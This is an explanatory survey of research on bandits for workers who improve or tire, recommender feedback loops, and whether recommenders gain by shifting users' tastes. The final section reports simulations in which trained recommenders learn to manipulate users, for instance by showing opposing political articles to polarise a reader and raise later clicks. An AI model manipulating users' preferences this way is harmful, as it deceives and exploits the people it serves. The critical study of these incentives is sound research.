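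A trial of ten tasks probably wouldn't reveal B's promise either. On average, B does 5 percentage points better on the last five tasks than on the first five, but chance alone typically moves that difference by about 30 points.

### Workers who learn and workers who tire

In *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits*, Heidari, Kearns and Roth (2016) model workers who improve with practice and workers who tire. They expect people to improve at unfamiliar tasks, such as tracing individual neurons in images of the brain, and to get worse at tedious ones, such as copying out licence plates. In their model, a worker's accuracy depends only on how many tasks that worker has done, so neither skill nor fatigue fades during a break, unlike in the tallying models or the warm-up effects seen in darts.

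If all the workers improve, the best plan gives every task to one person, but who that is depends on the number of tasks. In the example, it is A for 20 tasks and B for 22 or more.

Heidari and colleagues' algorithm for improving workers resembles successive elimination, except that it compares forecasts instead of averages. It assumes diminishing gains and that the platform can observe a worker's accuracy exactly. For each worker, it calculates two totals for the whole job:

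- The pessimistic total assumes that the worker stops improving now.
- The optimistic total assumes that the worker keeps gaining at the current rate until reaching 100 percent.

In each round, the algorithm gives every remaining worker one task. It then drops any worker whose optimistic total is at or below another worker's pessimistic total. For a job of 1,000 tasks, both of A's totals are 600 because A never changes. B's pessimistic total is 599.45 after eleven tasks and 609.34 after twelve, so the algorithm drops A after twelve rounds. The job ends with only about 2.4 fewer correct answers than if B had done every task.

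When all the workers get worse with use, a greedy rule is nearly perfect. The platform tries each worker once and then always picks whoever did best on their latest task. Heidari and colleagues prove that this loses at most one correct answer per worker compared with the best plan, however many tasks there are. The platform may notice each worker's decline one task late, but the workers it passes over would not have improved with use.

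This result mostly holds under noise. *Rotting Bandits Are No Harder Than Stochastic Ones* presents an algorithm that averages recent results over windows of increasing length. With K workers and T tasks, its regret is of order √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors, about the same as when workers never change. But this guarantee requires every worker to decline for the same reason. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) proves that if one worker gets worse with use and another with time, any method can have regret proportional to T. A platform could save the first worker for later, but the second may be good only until a date the platform doesn't know.

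Heidari and colleagues left open the case of people who improve and then tire. *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret* (Lindner, Heidari and Krause, 2021) models this case with "single-peaked" bandits, in which results rise by shrinking steps to a peak and then fall. Its algorithm, Single-Peaked Optimism, first gives each worker about log T of the T tasks, then always picks the worker with the best optimistic forecast for the rest of the job. The forecast extends an improving worker's latest gain in a straight line up to the maximum, and holds a declining worker's accuracy at its current level. A promising novice therefore keeps getting work until their improvement falls short of the forecast, and a tiring expert keeps getting it until another worker's forecast is higher.

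Lindner and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of time steps, T, when observations contain no noise. They offer a heuristic for noisy observations. In their experiments, the algorithm did better than standard ones, especially over long runs.

The model doesn't account for recovery through rest. Only the number of tasks counts, so a labeller who is worn out on Monday evening is still worn out on Tuesday morning. A platform using the model would replace tired workers instead of bringing them back after a break.

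### How much a platform can lose

Testing workers takes more tasks when their improvement is permanent. If only recent tasks affect a worker's performance, the platform can see them at their best after a limited run, but a worker who keeps learning may need a large share of the whole job to reach that point.

*Mitigating Disparity while Maximizing Reward* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2022) proves how much a platform can lose by not knowing which workers will keep improving. Suppose a platform has ten workers and 1,000 tasks. Each worker starts with near-zero accuracy and gains a tenth of a percentage point per task. Nine stop improving at 10 percent, after 100 tasks, while the tenth can reach 100 percent. Giving the tenth worker every task would produce about 500 correct answers. But the workers look identical for their first 100 tasks, and any fixed rule for assigning tasks must give at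 least one of them no more than 100. If that worker is the one who would have kept improving, the platform gets at most 100 correct answers.

The platform's total here is a fifth of the best possible total. Researchers call the ratio between the two totals the competitive ratio. Patil and colleagues show that for k workers, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a ratio below k/2. Regret in such cases is proportional to T, even if the platform knows the size of the job in advance.

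This is consistent with Heidari and colleagues' result that regret eventually becomes a negligible share of the total. They keep the same workers as the job gets longer, so everyone's improvement eventually levels off. In the ten-worker example, a longer job comes with different workers, who take longer to show their limits.

Choosing at random helps, because no worker is then certain to be overlooked. Joint work with Avrim Blum in Ravichandran's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026), shows that the unavoidable factor for randomised algorithms is close to √k. The hardest case for them has fewer, longer trials. With 100 workers and 10,000 tasks, suppose all but one worker stop improving after 1,000 tasks, at an accuracy of 10 percent. The platform can test at most ten people for that long, so its chance of finding the exception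 is at most one in ten. Its expected total is at most about 1,400 correct answers, compared with 5,000 for the best plan.

The matching algorithm picks workers in random order. It keeps each worker while their accuracy on task number t is above t/T times the best worker's final accuracy, and otherwise drops them permanently. With diminishing gains, the best worker never falls below this threshold, so the algorithm keeps that person once it finds them. If the platform doesn't know the best final accuracy, it can use half the job to narrow down the value and then guess, which raises the factor from order √k to order √k log k.

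An algorithm with a good worst case can still produce mediocre results in ordinary cases. If this algorithm were given the best final accuracy, 80 percent, and happened to start with A, it would give A about 750 of the 1,000 tasks before trying B. The proven guarantee is also weak, at best about an eightieth of the best total for 100 workers.

Ravichandran also reports a better bound for people who do most of their learning early. If everyone has at least half of their final skill after a quarter of the job, and similarly at other points, the factor for 100 workers falls from about 10 to about 5, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) suggests tuning the algorithm on past jobs to exploit such regularities. When Ravichandran tested this kind of tuning on learning curves from 22 machine-learning methods,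 the setting made little difference on most of the 27 datasets.

### Who gets the chance to improve

Patil and colleagues argue that a rule based on current performance gives more opportunities to an "early gifted" option and holds back a "late bloomer". They have education and employment in mind, and note that a group's low performance today may reflect past exclusion.

Sharing tasks equally is a remedy that can greatly reduce the platform's total output. Suppose only one of ten workers can learn a task, and that person improves steadily throughout the job. Under equal sharing, they do a tenth of the tasks and reach only a tenth of the skill they would have reached by doing them all, so the platform gets about a hundredth of the best possible total. In general, Patil and colleagues show that taking turns among k workers has a competitive ratio of order k², meaning that the best possible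 total can exceed the total from taking turns by a factor that grows as k².

Their own algorithm estimates how many correct answers each worker would have if they had done as many tasks as the busiest worker so far and kept improving at their latest rate. It gives the next task to the worker with the highest estimate, or to whoever has done fewer tasks if there is a tie. It works even if the length of the job isn't known in advance, and its competitive ratio is of order k, the best possible for a deterministic method.

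The table applies the different rules to A and B over 1,000 tasks, assuming that the platform observes their accuracy exactly.

| Rule | Tasks for A | Expected correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick whoever is more accurate now | 1,000 | 600 |
| Take turns | 500 | 695 |
| Compare each worker with the busiest | 21 or 22 | 791 |
| Compare optimistic and pessimistic totals | 12 | 793 |
| Single-Peaked Optimism | 7 | 794 |
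| Give everything to B | 0 | 795 |

Patil and colleagues prove that, given enough time, their algorithm brings every worker as close as one likes to their true potential, the level they would approach with unlimited practice. It needs no separate fairness rule, because the platform could lose too much by giving up on someone who is still improving. But the guarantee has no time limit, so a slow learner among many workers could wait a very long time to get close to that level.

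The guarantee also covers skill but not income. A has nothing left to learn, so the algorithm can give A no work after the first 22 tasks and still meet the guarantee. Lindner and colleagues defend a similar principle, that opportunities should go to those who will make the best use of them, but they add that need and rights should come first in many areas. A worker who depends on the platform for a living might reasonably count platform work among those areas.

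### Learning from right and wrong answers

A real platform usually sees only whether an answer was right, so it has to estimate improvement from noisy results. *Rising Rested MAB with Linear Drift* measures how much performance is lost to this uncertainty when each worker's expected result rises in a straight line. Its simplest algorithm gives every worker the same number of tasks, then estimates each worker's rate of improvement by comparing their average results in the first and second halves. It then projects each worker's results to the end of the job and gives all the remaining tasks to the worker with the highest forecast.

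An error of 0.0001 in the estimated gain per task becomes an error of 0.5 in the forecast for 5,000 tasks later. With T tasks and K workers, the resulting regret is of order T^(4/5) × K^(3/5), and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, the regret for ten workers and a million tasks is about 250,000, compared with 3,200 for workers whose accuracy never changes.

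Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2025), in *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits*, describe the difficulty another way, by counting the tasks the best worker must do before their average so far exceeds every rival's average over the whole job. For B, that number is 22. After that, the platform can proceed much as if accuracies were fixed. They study Thompson sampling, a popular method that draws a plausible accuracy for each worker from the record and picks the worker with the highest draw. To keep it from abandoning someone like B too soon, they first give every worker a set number of tasks. The platform has to choose that number without knowing that B needs 22.

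Huang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *From Novice to Expert*, apply these ideas to crowdsensing, in which people use their phones to report potholes, check shop prices or measure noise. They assume that each worker's quality rises at a steady rate and then levels off. Workers also differ in the resources they use, such as time, and the platform has a fixed budget.

Their algorithm fits a line to each worker's results and adds a margin for uncertainty. It also estimates each worker's cost, subtracts a margin, and picks the worker with the most quality per unit of cost. To detect when a worker has stopped improving, it predicts their next result twice, once from the latest results and once from the batch before. If the predictions differ enough, it treats the trend as changed and starts a new fit.

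Huang and colleagues prove that regret grows only with the logarithm of the budget, far slower than T^(4/5), if the number of tasks each person needs to reach a plateau is treated as a constant. When learning takes up a large part of the job, that number grows with the job. The margins in the proof are also very wide. With a budget of 1,000 and a cost of at most 1 per task, the margin is larger than the entire quality scale until a worker has done more than 3,500 tasks.

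The algorithm consistently beat the alternatives in simulations, including some in which workers improved at a changing rate. The simulations test how well the algorithm handles the assumed kind of learning, but they don't measure how common such learning is among real workers.

Huang and colleagues cite data from Topcoder, a programming contest platform, as evidence that real workers improve. Developers' accuracy there rose with the number of tasks they had completed and then levelled off. This fits their model, but practice may not be the whole explanation. If weaker developers tend to give up early, those who have completed many tasks will be better on average even if nobody has learned anything. Programming is also very different from labelling images or photographing potholes.

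Huang and colleagues don't model workers refusing tasks, joining or leaving, and the other models also assume a fixed set of workers. In all of them, a platform can give B no tasks for months and B will still be available when it wants to assign some. A real worker who gets no tasks earns nothing and may have moved to another platform by then.

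## How do recommendations and responses reinforce each other?

A film recommender learns mostly about the films it shows, because those are the ones users respond to. Their responses make it more likely to show the same films again. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop.

Such a loop can run without changing viewers' tastes. In this case, which we can call a data loop, only the system's estimate of their tastes gets worse. In a taste loop, viewers' tastes do change, and the system responds to the new ones. As with the viewer whose log filled up with comedies, we can't tell from the record alone which loop produced it.

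### When only the data change

Suppose half of viewers would finish film A and the same share would finish film B. A service shows each film to ten people, and by chance six finish A and four finish B. It then shows A to the next 100 people, and about 50 finish it. If the service ranks films by how many people finished them, A now looks 14 times as popular as B. Ranking them by the share of viewers who finished is fairer, but B's share stays at 40 percent because the service never shows it again.

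Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this problem for whole populations of users. According to *T-RECS* (2021), which reruns the experiment with a new simulation tool, each item has a true utility for each user, who knows it only imperfectly. The system shows the items with the highest predicted utility, and the user picks one, partly based on its position in the list. The rerun compares systems that train once with systems that keep retraining on choices they have influenced.

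People with similar tastes should get similar recommendations, so some similarity in their behaviour is not a problem. In a simulation, Chaney and colleagues found that the feedback loop between recommendations and responses made users' behaviour more alike than ideal recommendations would have, without a matching gain in utility. According to *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, this simulation and one by Mansoury and colleagues (2020) both show how small initial biases can grow into large imbalances.

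### Two years of simulated shopping

In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used the purchase histories of real Amazon customers. After filtering, the data covered 2,191 people and 1,561 product categories, which served as the items. The researchers set up the model with the first six months of data, then simulated two years of purchases, keeping customers' actual shopping days and the number of items they had bought.

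The adoption rate is the probability that a simulated shopper follows the recommender for a given purchase. If she follows it, she picks one of 20 recommended items. Otherwise, she picks from a list in which 40 percent of the items are generally popular, 40 percent are items she has often bought and 20 percent are new to her. The researchers retrained the recommender every month on recent purchases, including those it had influenced.

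The study measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and close to 1 when nearly all of them go to one item. As the adoption rate rose from 0 to 1, individuals' purchases became more even on average, with the coefficient falling by 11 to 35 percent depending on the algorithm. For most algorithms, though, the purchases of all shoppers together became more concentrated on a few items. This combination is known as the diversity paradox.

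Recommendations can spread each shopper's purchases more evenly while concentrating total sales on a few products. Suppose ten shoppers each buy a different speciality eight times, coffee once and vitamins once. A recommender then promotes coffee and vitamins to everyone, and each shopper buys her speciality four times, coffee three times and vitamins three times. The Gini coefficient for each shopper's purchases falls from 0.47 to 0.07. But coffee and vitamins now sell 30 units each while each speciality sells four, so the coefficient for all purchases combined rises from 0.03 to 0.43.

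The effects differed a lot between algorithms. With full adoption, LightGCN, which learns from the network of who bought what, recommended only the 20 most popular items. It raised the average overlap between two shoppers' purchases by as much as 110 percent. NeuMF, a neural network and the most accurate system in the test, reduced the overlap by up to 33 percent, and collective diversity under full adoption was about the same as with no recommendations. Neither algorithm had much effect on the least active tenth of shoppers.

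The individual Gini coefficient also has a weakness, because it covers only the items a person has bought. Someone who buys only coffee has a coefficient of 0, the same as someone who divides her purchases equally among 20 products. The coefficient can therefore fall when people buy the same few things more evenly, without trying anything new. Barlacchi and colleagues note that the apparent rise in individual diversity came mainly from repeated purchases of a few popular items.

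### More diverse than what?

In 2026, most of the same researchers studied the question again in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, using eight algorithms and adding a second dataset from the music service Last.fm. After filtering, the data covered 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 Last.fm listeners.

They first compared the end results at different adoption rates. On Last.fm, individual listening was much more even at high adoption rates, while collective listening changed little. On Amazon, the effect on individuals was mild, but sales usually became more concentrated. With one algorithm, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption.

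At a fixed adoption rate, individual diversity fell steadily from month to month in the simulations, on both datasets and with every algorithm. People who relied more on recommendations started out with more even consumption, but it still narrowed over time. The paper therefore calls the increase in individual diversity illusory.

The paper reports that diversity declines at all adoption rates, and the rates it tested include zero, at which nobody follows a recommendation. If diversity falls even then, something other than the recommender must be narrowing people's choices. A likely cause is the rule for independent choices, which takes 40 percent of the candidates from what a person already buys most. Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing people who follow it with people who don't, after the same length of time. In that comparison, following recommendations is still associated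 with more even consumption on Last.fm and, with some algorithms, on Amazon.

Neither simulation includes taste as a separate quantity. When shoppers choose for themselves, an item's score depends on its general popularity, how evenly spread the shopper's past purchases are, a bonus for rare items, and chance. Two equally popular items therefore have the same score for a given shopper, apart from chance. Simulated purchases change the scores and the candidate lists, so behaviour changes over time, but a growing love of coffee can't be distinguished from a habit of buying it.

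### When each click raises interest

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model a taste loop. They represent a user's interest in an item as a number, and a higher number makes a click more likely. In their simulation, each showing changes her interest by a fixed amount δ (delta):

- if she clicks, new interest = old interest + δ
- if she doesn't, new interest = old interest − δ

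At an interest of 0, she clicks half the time, so gains and losses balance on average. At 1, she clicks 73 percent of the time, and her interest grows by an average of 0.73δ − 0.27δ = 0.46δ per showing. At 2, it grows by an average of 0.76δ. Below 0, the same process drives her interest down. Her interest can grow without limit, but at 5 she already clicks more than 99 percent of the time, so further growth barely changes how often she clicks.

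Jiang and colleagues call interest degenerate when it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. They prove that this happens, under either of two sets of conditions, if the service never stops showing the item:

- Interest passes any limit at some point, though it may come back, if there is a level above which it always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. This is weak degeneracy.
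- Interest goes to an extreme for good if, in addition, single changes are limited in size, very high interest rises on average by at least some minimum amount, and very low interest falls by at least that much. This is strong degeneracy.

Weak degeneracy is such a loose condition that it holds even for a user who gets bored. If δ is negative, clicking an item lowers her interest in it and ignoring it raises her interest. A long run of unlikely refusals could still raise her interest to any level, though her interest would nearly always stay close to 0. Jiang and colleagues drew δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01 and state that interest in every item then goes to plus or minus infinity. Their theorem supports this only for positive δ. With a negative δ, high interest tends to fall back.

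The recommender affects how quickly a user's interests become extreme. In the simulation, it showed five items at a time for 5,000 steps. Her interests became extreme fastest when the system had exact data on which items would gain interest fastest, and next fastest when it had exact data on her current interests. Two standard bandit algorithms, which learned from clicks, were slower. Random selection was slowest, but her interests still became extreme. Better predictions therefore sped up the process, and some exploration can too, if it helps the system find the items that gain her interest fastest.

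Jiang and colleagues suggest limiting how often each item appears, which requires a steady supply of new ones. With five items per step and a limit of 100 showings each, the service needs a new item every 20 steps. This is easy if the items are individual videos. But an item in their model can also be a whole category. If a viewer is becoming obsessed with conspiracy theories, a new conspiracy video doesn't count as a new item.

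The model treats interest in each item separately. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) criticises this because recommenders rely on connections between users and between items. The paper also describes a 2021 study by Kalimeris and colleagues of preference amplification, in which recommendations strengthen a user's existing tastes. Their remedy was to learn a stable fixed point, a state in which recommendations no longer change the user's preferences. According to the 2022 paper, this method works only for recommenders based on matrix factorisation.

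### Sixty degrees from an item

The model in Dean and Morgenstern's *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) does connect items. It represents a user's preferences and each item as arrows of length 1, and the user's affinity for an item is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. Affinity is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

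After each recommendation, the preferences change as follows:

new preferences = old preferences + η × affinity × item, rescaled to length 1

The step size η (eta) sets how strongly people react. Preferences turn towards the item if the affinity is positive and away from it if the affinity is negative. This is biased assimilation, a pattern from research on political opinion in which people move closer to views they already lean towards and further from views they dislike.

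Suppose the item points along the first axis and the viewer's preferences are 60 degrees away, at (0.5, 0.866). Her affinity is 0.5. With η = 1, the update adds 0.5 × (1, 0) and gives (1, 0.866), which is 40.9 degrees from the item. Rescaling this vector doesn't change its direction. Her affinity is now 0.756, so the next showing adds a larger amount, 0.756 × (1, 0), and leaves her preferences 23.4 degrees from the item.

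In general, each showing divides the tangent of the angle by 1 + η. The figures here follow the proof, which has an exponent of −2t, rather than the printed proposition, which has −t and so gives a slower rate. Dean and Morgenstern also consider people who become less sensitive over time, which the last column of the table represents with step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

| Showings | Angle with a fixed step size of 1 | Affinity with a fixed step size of 1 | Angle with a shrinking step size |
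| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60° | 0.50 | 60° |
| 1 | 40.9° | 0.76 | 40.9° |
| 2 | 23.4° | 0.92 | 30° |
| 3 | 12.2° | 0.98 | 23.4° |
| 10 | 0.1° | 1.00 | 8.9° |

Her taste eventually matches the film in both cases, so the service can get high ratings very easily. If the loss for each showing is 1 minus her affinity for the film, the total loss with the fixed step size is only about 0.86, however long the service runs. Repetition turns any film she likes even slightly into her favourite, so the service doesn't need to find the one she liked most at the start.

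The same rule separates people who start out almost identical. If two viewers start at 89 and 91 degrees from an item, neither cares much about it. After ten showings with η = 1, the first is about 3 degrees from the item and the second is about 3 degrees from its opposite. Dean and Morgenstern report an earlier result that, under biased assimilation, a population in which everyone sees the same content almost surely splits into two opposed camps in the long run, even if the content is random.

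Dean and Morgenstern therefore consider a different goal, keeping the user's preferences close to where they started. Suppose that comedy and drama are at right angles and a viewer's preferences are 45 degrees from each. With η = 1, a comedy moves her preferences to about 27 degrees from comedy, and a drama then moves them exactly back to 45. Dean and Morgenstern's algorithm chooses a mix of items that leaves a user's preferences roughly unchanged, provided the catalogue is varied enough. The algorithm needs those preferences as input, and they give conditions under which a service can infer them from the user's reactions, even though each item it shows her to do so also changes them a little.

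### Opinions in a closed loop

Models of opinion differ on whether a recommender makes people more extreme. It did in a 2021 model by Rossi and colleagues, but in a 2023 model by Lanzetti and colleagues the overall distribution of opinions stayed the same. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics*, trace the difference to the content available. The first model had only two articles, one at each extreme, while the second allowed content at any position.

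In Davidson and Ye's own simulations, 500 users hold opinions between −1 and 1, and the videos take evenly spaced positions over the same range. After each video, a user's opinion becomes:

new opinion = 0.9 × (w × video's position + (1 − w) × old opinion) + 0.1 × original opinion

Here w is the share of the video that the user watches. Users watch more when they and the video are on the same side of neutral, especially if both are far from it.

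With two positions, −1 and 1, the population split into two extreme groups. With three, the neutral video went viral and drew opinions towards the middle. With 11 or more, most users got videos close to their own opinions and changed little. Giving personal history more weight than popularity increased polarisation, mainly in populations that began with moderate views. When popularity counted for more, everyone tended to see the same fairly neutral video, and polarisation fell.

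These users are extremely impressionable. If someone whose original and current opinion is 0.2 watches 73 percent of a video at position 1, her opinion rises to 0.73. Davidson and Ye reran the simulations with the weight lowered from 0.9 to 0.2 and found a similar pattern with much smaller effects. Their model also allows only one video to go viral when there are more than two positions, so opposing camps can't each have their own viral video.

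Users in these models keep watching no matter how their opinions change. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) instead models a user who notices the change and resists it. Whenever her opinion is too far from her original one, she permanently reduces her chance of clicking by a fixed proportion. When she doesn't click, only her original opinion and her friends' opinions affect her.

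Suppose a recommender keeps promoting position 1 to people who all start at −1. After a click, a user's new opinion is 40 percent her original opinion, 10 percent her friends' opinions and 50 percent the recommendation. People who always click end up at about 0.11. If a user's tolerance is smaller than that change, her chance of clicking falls to zero in the long run. On her own she would return to −1, but her friends still click, and their influence keeps her at about −0.78.

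A user who resists also loses whatever she enjoyed about the content. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh find that resisting is worthwhile only if she cares enough about keeping her original opinion. She ends up leaving entirely partly because, under their rule, her chance of clicking can fall but never recover.

### Do simulations only return what went into them?

Researchers chose the rules behind all of these results, so the simulations may only reflect their assumptions. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes two sources for such rules, existing models and data on users. Many of the existing models describe how people change one another's opinions, and a rule for political arguments may not apply to someone choosing a film.

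The objection holds for the direction of a taste loop. Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge that boredom would reverse it, because repetition would make the item less attractive. The result also depends on whether people are pulled back towards their original opinion. In the example above, that pull stops people who always click at 0.11, while the viewer in Dean and Morgenstern's model has no such pull and her taste moves all the way to the item. So these models can't establish that real tastes become extreme.

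Other conclusions need fewer assumptions. A data loop arises whenever people choose partly from what a system shows them and the system learns from those choices without correcting for its influence. Jiang and colleagues' model and Dean and Morgenstern's use quite different mathematics, but both produce runaway interest as long as liking an item makes people like it more and nothing counteracts this. Random recommendations do not reliably stop it in either model.

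The findings on diversity are less secure. In both of Barlacchi and colleagues' studies, sales on Amazon became more concentrated with most algorithms, but the effect was weak on Last.fm. Whether shoppers became more alike depended on the algorithm. Individual diversity fell over time with all eight algorithms and both datasets, but every test used the same rule for how people choose on their own. Both studies cite 2020 research in which a different choice rule significantly changed the predicted diversity.

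Learning the rule from data would avoid some of this guesswork, but a platform's logs come from a data loop. A model trained on clicks alone could therefore learn a taste loop that isn't there. To tell the two loops apart, the platform would have to vary what it shows independently of users' past behaviour, for example by choosing some recommendations at random.

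## Does a system gain by changing its users?

In the models of taste loops, people's interests could become extreme even when the recommender did not plan ahead. A recommender that plans over weeks or months may also gain by changing people's tastes, as when the casual viewer becomes a football fan and watches more.

### More predictable users

Companies typically design social media algorithms to maximise clicks. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that such an algorithm will change people's preferences to make them more predictable, because it can then supply items they are likely to click on. He says that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

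A blog post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quotes this passage and questions it. The blogger accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave like this, but is surprised by the claim that existing ones do. Making people more predictable is probably hard, so noise or the gains from matching people's present tastes could swamp any benefit. The blogger also points out that a recommender can make clicks easier to predict without changing anyone's preferences. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may click on its later videos just because she now knows about it.

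A system that maximises clicks gains from users with a strong taste for something it can supply, and predictability alone is of little use to it. Suppose one viewer clicks on 90 percent of comedies and 10 percent of dramas, while another clicks on 10 percent of both. They are equally predictable, but a service that knows their habits can get a click from the first viewer 90 percent of the time and from the second only 10 percent.

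Russell's argument therefore holds only if some tastes produce more clicks than others and recommendations can move people towards those tastes. The extra clicks must outweigh any lost along the way. Training must also give the system credit for clicks that come much later, and detect this benefit despite the noise. Mere exposure experiments offer some evidence that recommendations could change tastes, at least for a short time. Most simulations assume that they can, and test whether the system learns to benefit from changing them.

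### Incentives that a short horizon hides

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that training a system only on immediate results can fail to remove its incentive to change users. They call an incentive hidden if a learning algorithm doesn't act on it, even though doing so would improve the algorithm's score. Changing the training method can cause the algorithm to start acting on the incentive, even if the scoring rule stays the same.

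One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous choice. The table shows the program's reward in each round.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. A myopic program should therefore always defect, even though it would do better in the long run by always cooperating. Krueger and colleagues count cooperation as a failure here because it means the program is acting on an incentive that a myopic program should ignore.

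With ordinary training, the programs almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies of a program learn in parallel and the procedure regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward. But a copy that usually cooperated had probably cooperated in the previous round, so it tended to score 0, while habitual defectors scored −0.5. Selection therefore favoured the cooperators, and large populations often ended up cooperating.

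Cooperation sometimes emerged even without selection. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, should have ignored the future in this test, but in three of five runs it cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. The program mostly repeated its previous choice, so cooperation usually followed cooperation, which inflated the average reward for cooperating.

Companies could create a similar effect by choosing between recommenders themselves. Suppose a service tests two myopic recommenders on separate groups of users for a month and keeps the one with more engagement. If one has changed its users in a way that increases engagement, it has an advantage, even though neither optimizes for anything beyond the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not study such tests, but the selection works in the same way.

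One attempt to remove the advantage rotated the copies through parallel versions of the game. Each copy then faced the consequences of another copy's last choice, so cooperating helped a competitor. In most cases, this brought cooperation down to nearly the level seen with ordinary training.

The same remedy did not work in their simulated news service, which has several types of reader. Whenever the service puts a topic at the top of a reader's page, all readers of her type become more interested in that topic. They also become more or less likely to use the service, depending on how much they like the topic. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks.

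These rules guarantee that the readership will change, so the experiment tested whether selection increases the change. In 20 runs, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but readers' interests moved further and faster, and the mix of readers changed faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate. Below that level, population-based training was associated with less change than ordinary training.

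After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of reader remained. A service can therefore end up with more predictable users because the others have left, without changing anyone's mind. A company that saw only the overall accuracy of its predictions couldn't tell whether its users had changed their minds or the less predictable ones had left.

### Thirty political articles

Krueger and colleagues studied incentives that designers had tried to hide, but a long-horizon system is meant to take later rewards into account. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define user tampering as influencing people's opinions to increase later engagement.

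Tampering with users' preferences that a system could learn is distinct from tampering that it exploits. A system could learn tampering if its recommendations can change users' preferences in a way that raises its expected reward. It exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. By this definition, a system that changes people's tastes by accident is not exploiting tampering.

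In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user, one of five kinds in the simulation, starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Each right-wing article she is shown makes her more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a maximum of 75 percent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

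They trained the recommender with Q-learning, this time with credit for later clicks. With left-wing users, it went through three phases:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the articles, it mostly recommended centrist and left-wing ones, which revealed the user's leanings.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing articles, although she rarely clicked on them.
3. In the second half, it mostly recommended left-wing articles, which she was now more likely to click on.

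The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly gave centrists what they already liked, because it had no way to polarise them. The same three phases appeared with four kinds of user that were absent from its training.

The strategy can quickly increase total clicks. Suppose that seven right-wing articles are enough to raise the strongly left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles from 40 to 75 percent. The service loses about 2.1 clicks by showing them, because she would have clicked on 40 percent of left-wing articles but clicks on only 10 percent of right-wing ones. Each left-wing article after that brings in an extra 0.35 clicks, so the service recovers the loss after six articles. If it shows her eight left-wing articles before the right-wing ones and 15 after, it gets about 15 clicks from the 30 articles, compared with 12 if all 30 are left-wing.

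However, a much simpler recommender earned similar rewards. It chose sources at random for the first ten articles, then always picked the one with the most clicks per article so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept settling on the polarising strategy even though a less manipulative one did about as well. But ten random articles include more than three from the opposing side on average, so the simple recommender also polarised people somewhat. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the system gained by polarising users. A recommender trained on users with fixed opinions would have been a better benchmark.

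The two simulations use nearly opposite rules for how users change. In the news service, seeing a topic makes people more interested in it, while in the political simulation, seeing the other side's articles makes people more attached to their own side. In both cases, training produced a system that benefited from changing its users, so the incentive doesn't depend on one particular theory of how tastes change. But the researchers chose both rules, and neither simulation shows that real users can be changed profitably.

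Kasirzadeh and Evans also considered an existing proposal for removing the incentive to change users, which is to score recommendations by a model of the user's original preferences instead of her actual clicks. But people also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. If someone became interested in politics through her friends, such a system would keep giving her a feed that suited her earlier tastes.

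### Predicting a shift before launch

In a 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues propose predicting how a new recommender would affect users' preferences before a company launches it, then penalising changes that would not have happened anyway. They tested the method on simulated users, because checking the predictions requires knowing people's true preferences.

As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, these users' preferences and the items are directions on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. A user expects future menus to be exaggerated versions of the current one, and her preferences tend to move towards ones that such menus would satisfy well. This assumption adapts an economic theory in which people partly choose their own tastes.

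Users start with preferences around 130 degrees. They choose more consistently in some parts of the circle, with one peak at 80 degrees and a higher one at 270. Suppose a menu has equal amounts of two items, one that matches a user's preferences exactly and one at right angles to them. A user at 80 degrees picks the matching item 73 percent of the time, while a user at 270 degrees picks it 98 percent of the time. A service therefore gets more engagement from users it has moved to 270 degrees.

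This builds Russell's claim about predictable users into the simulation. Carroll and colleagues say they chose the set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that not every real setting will have this property.

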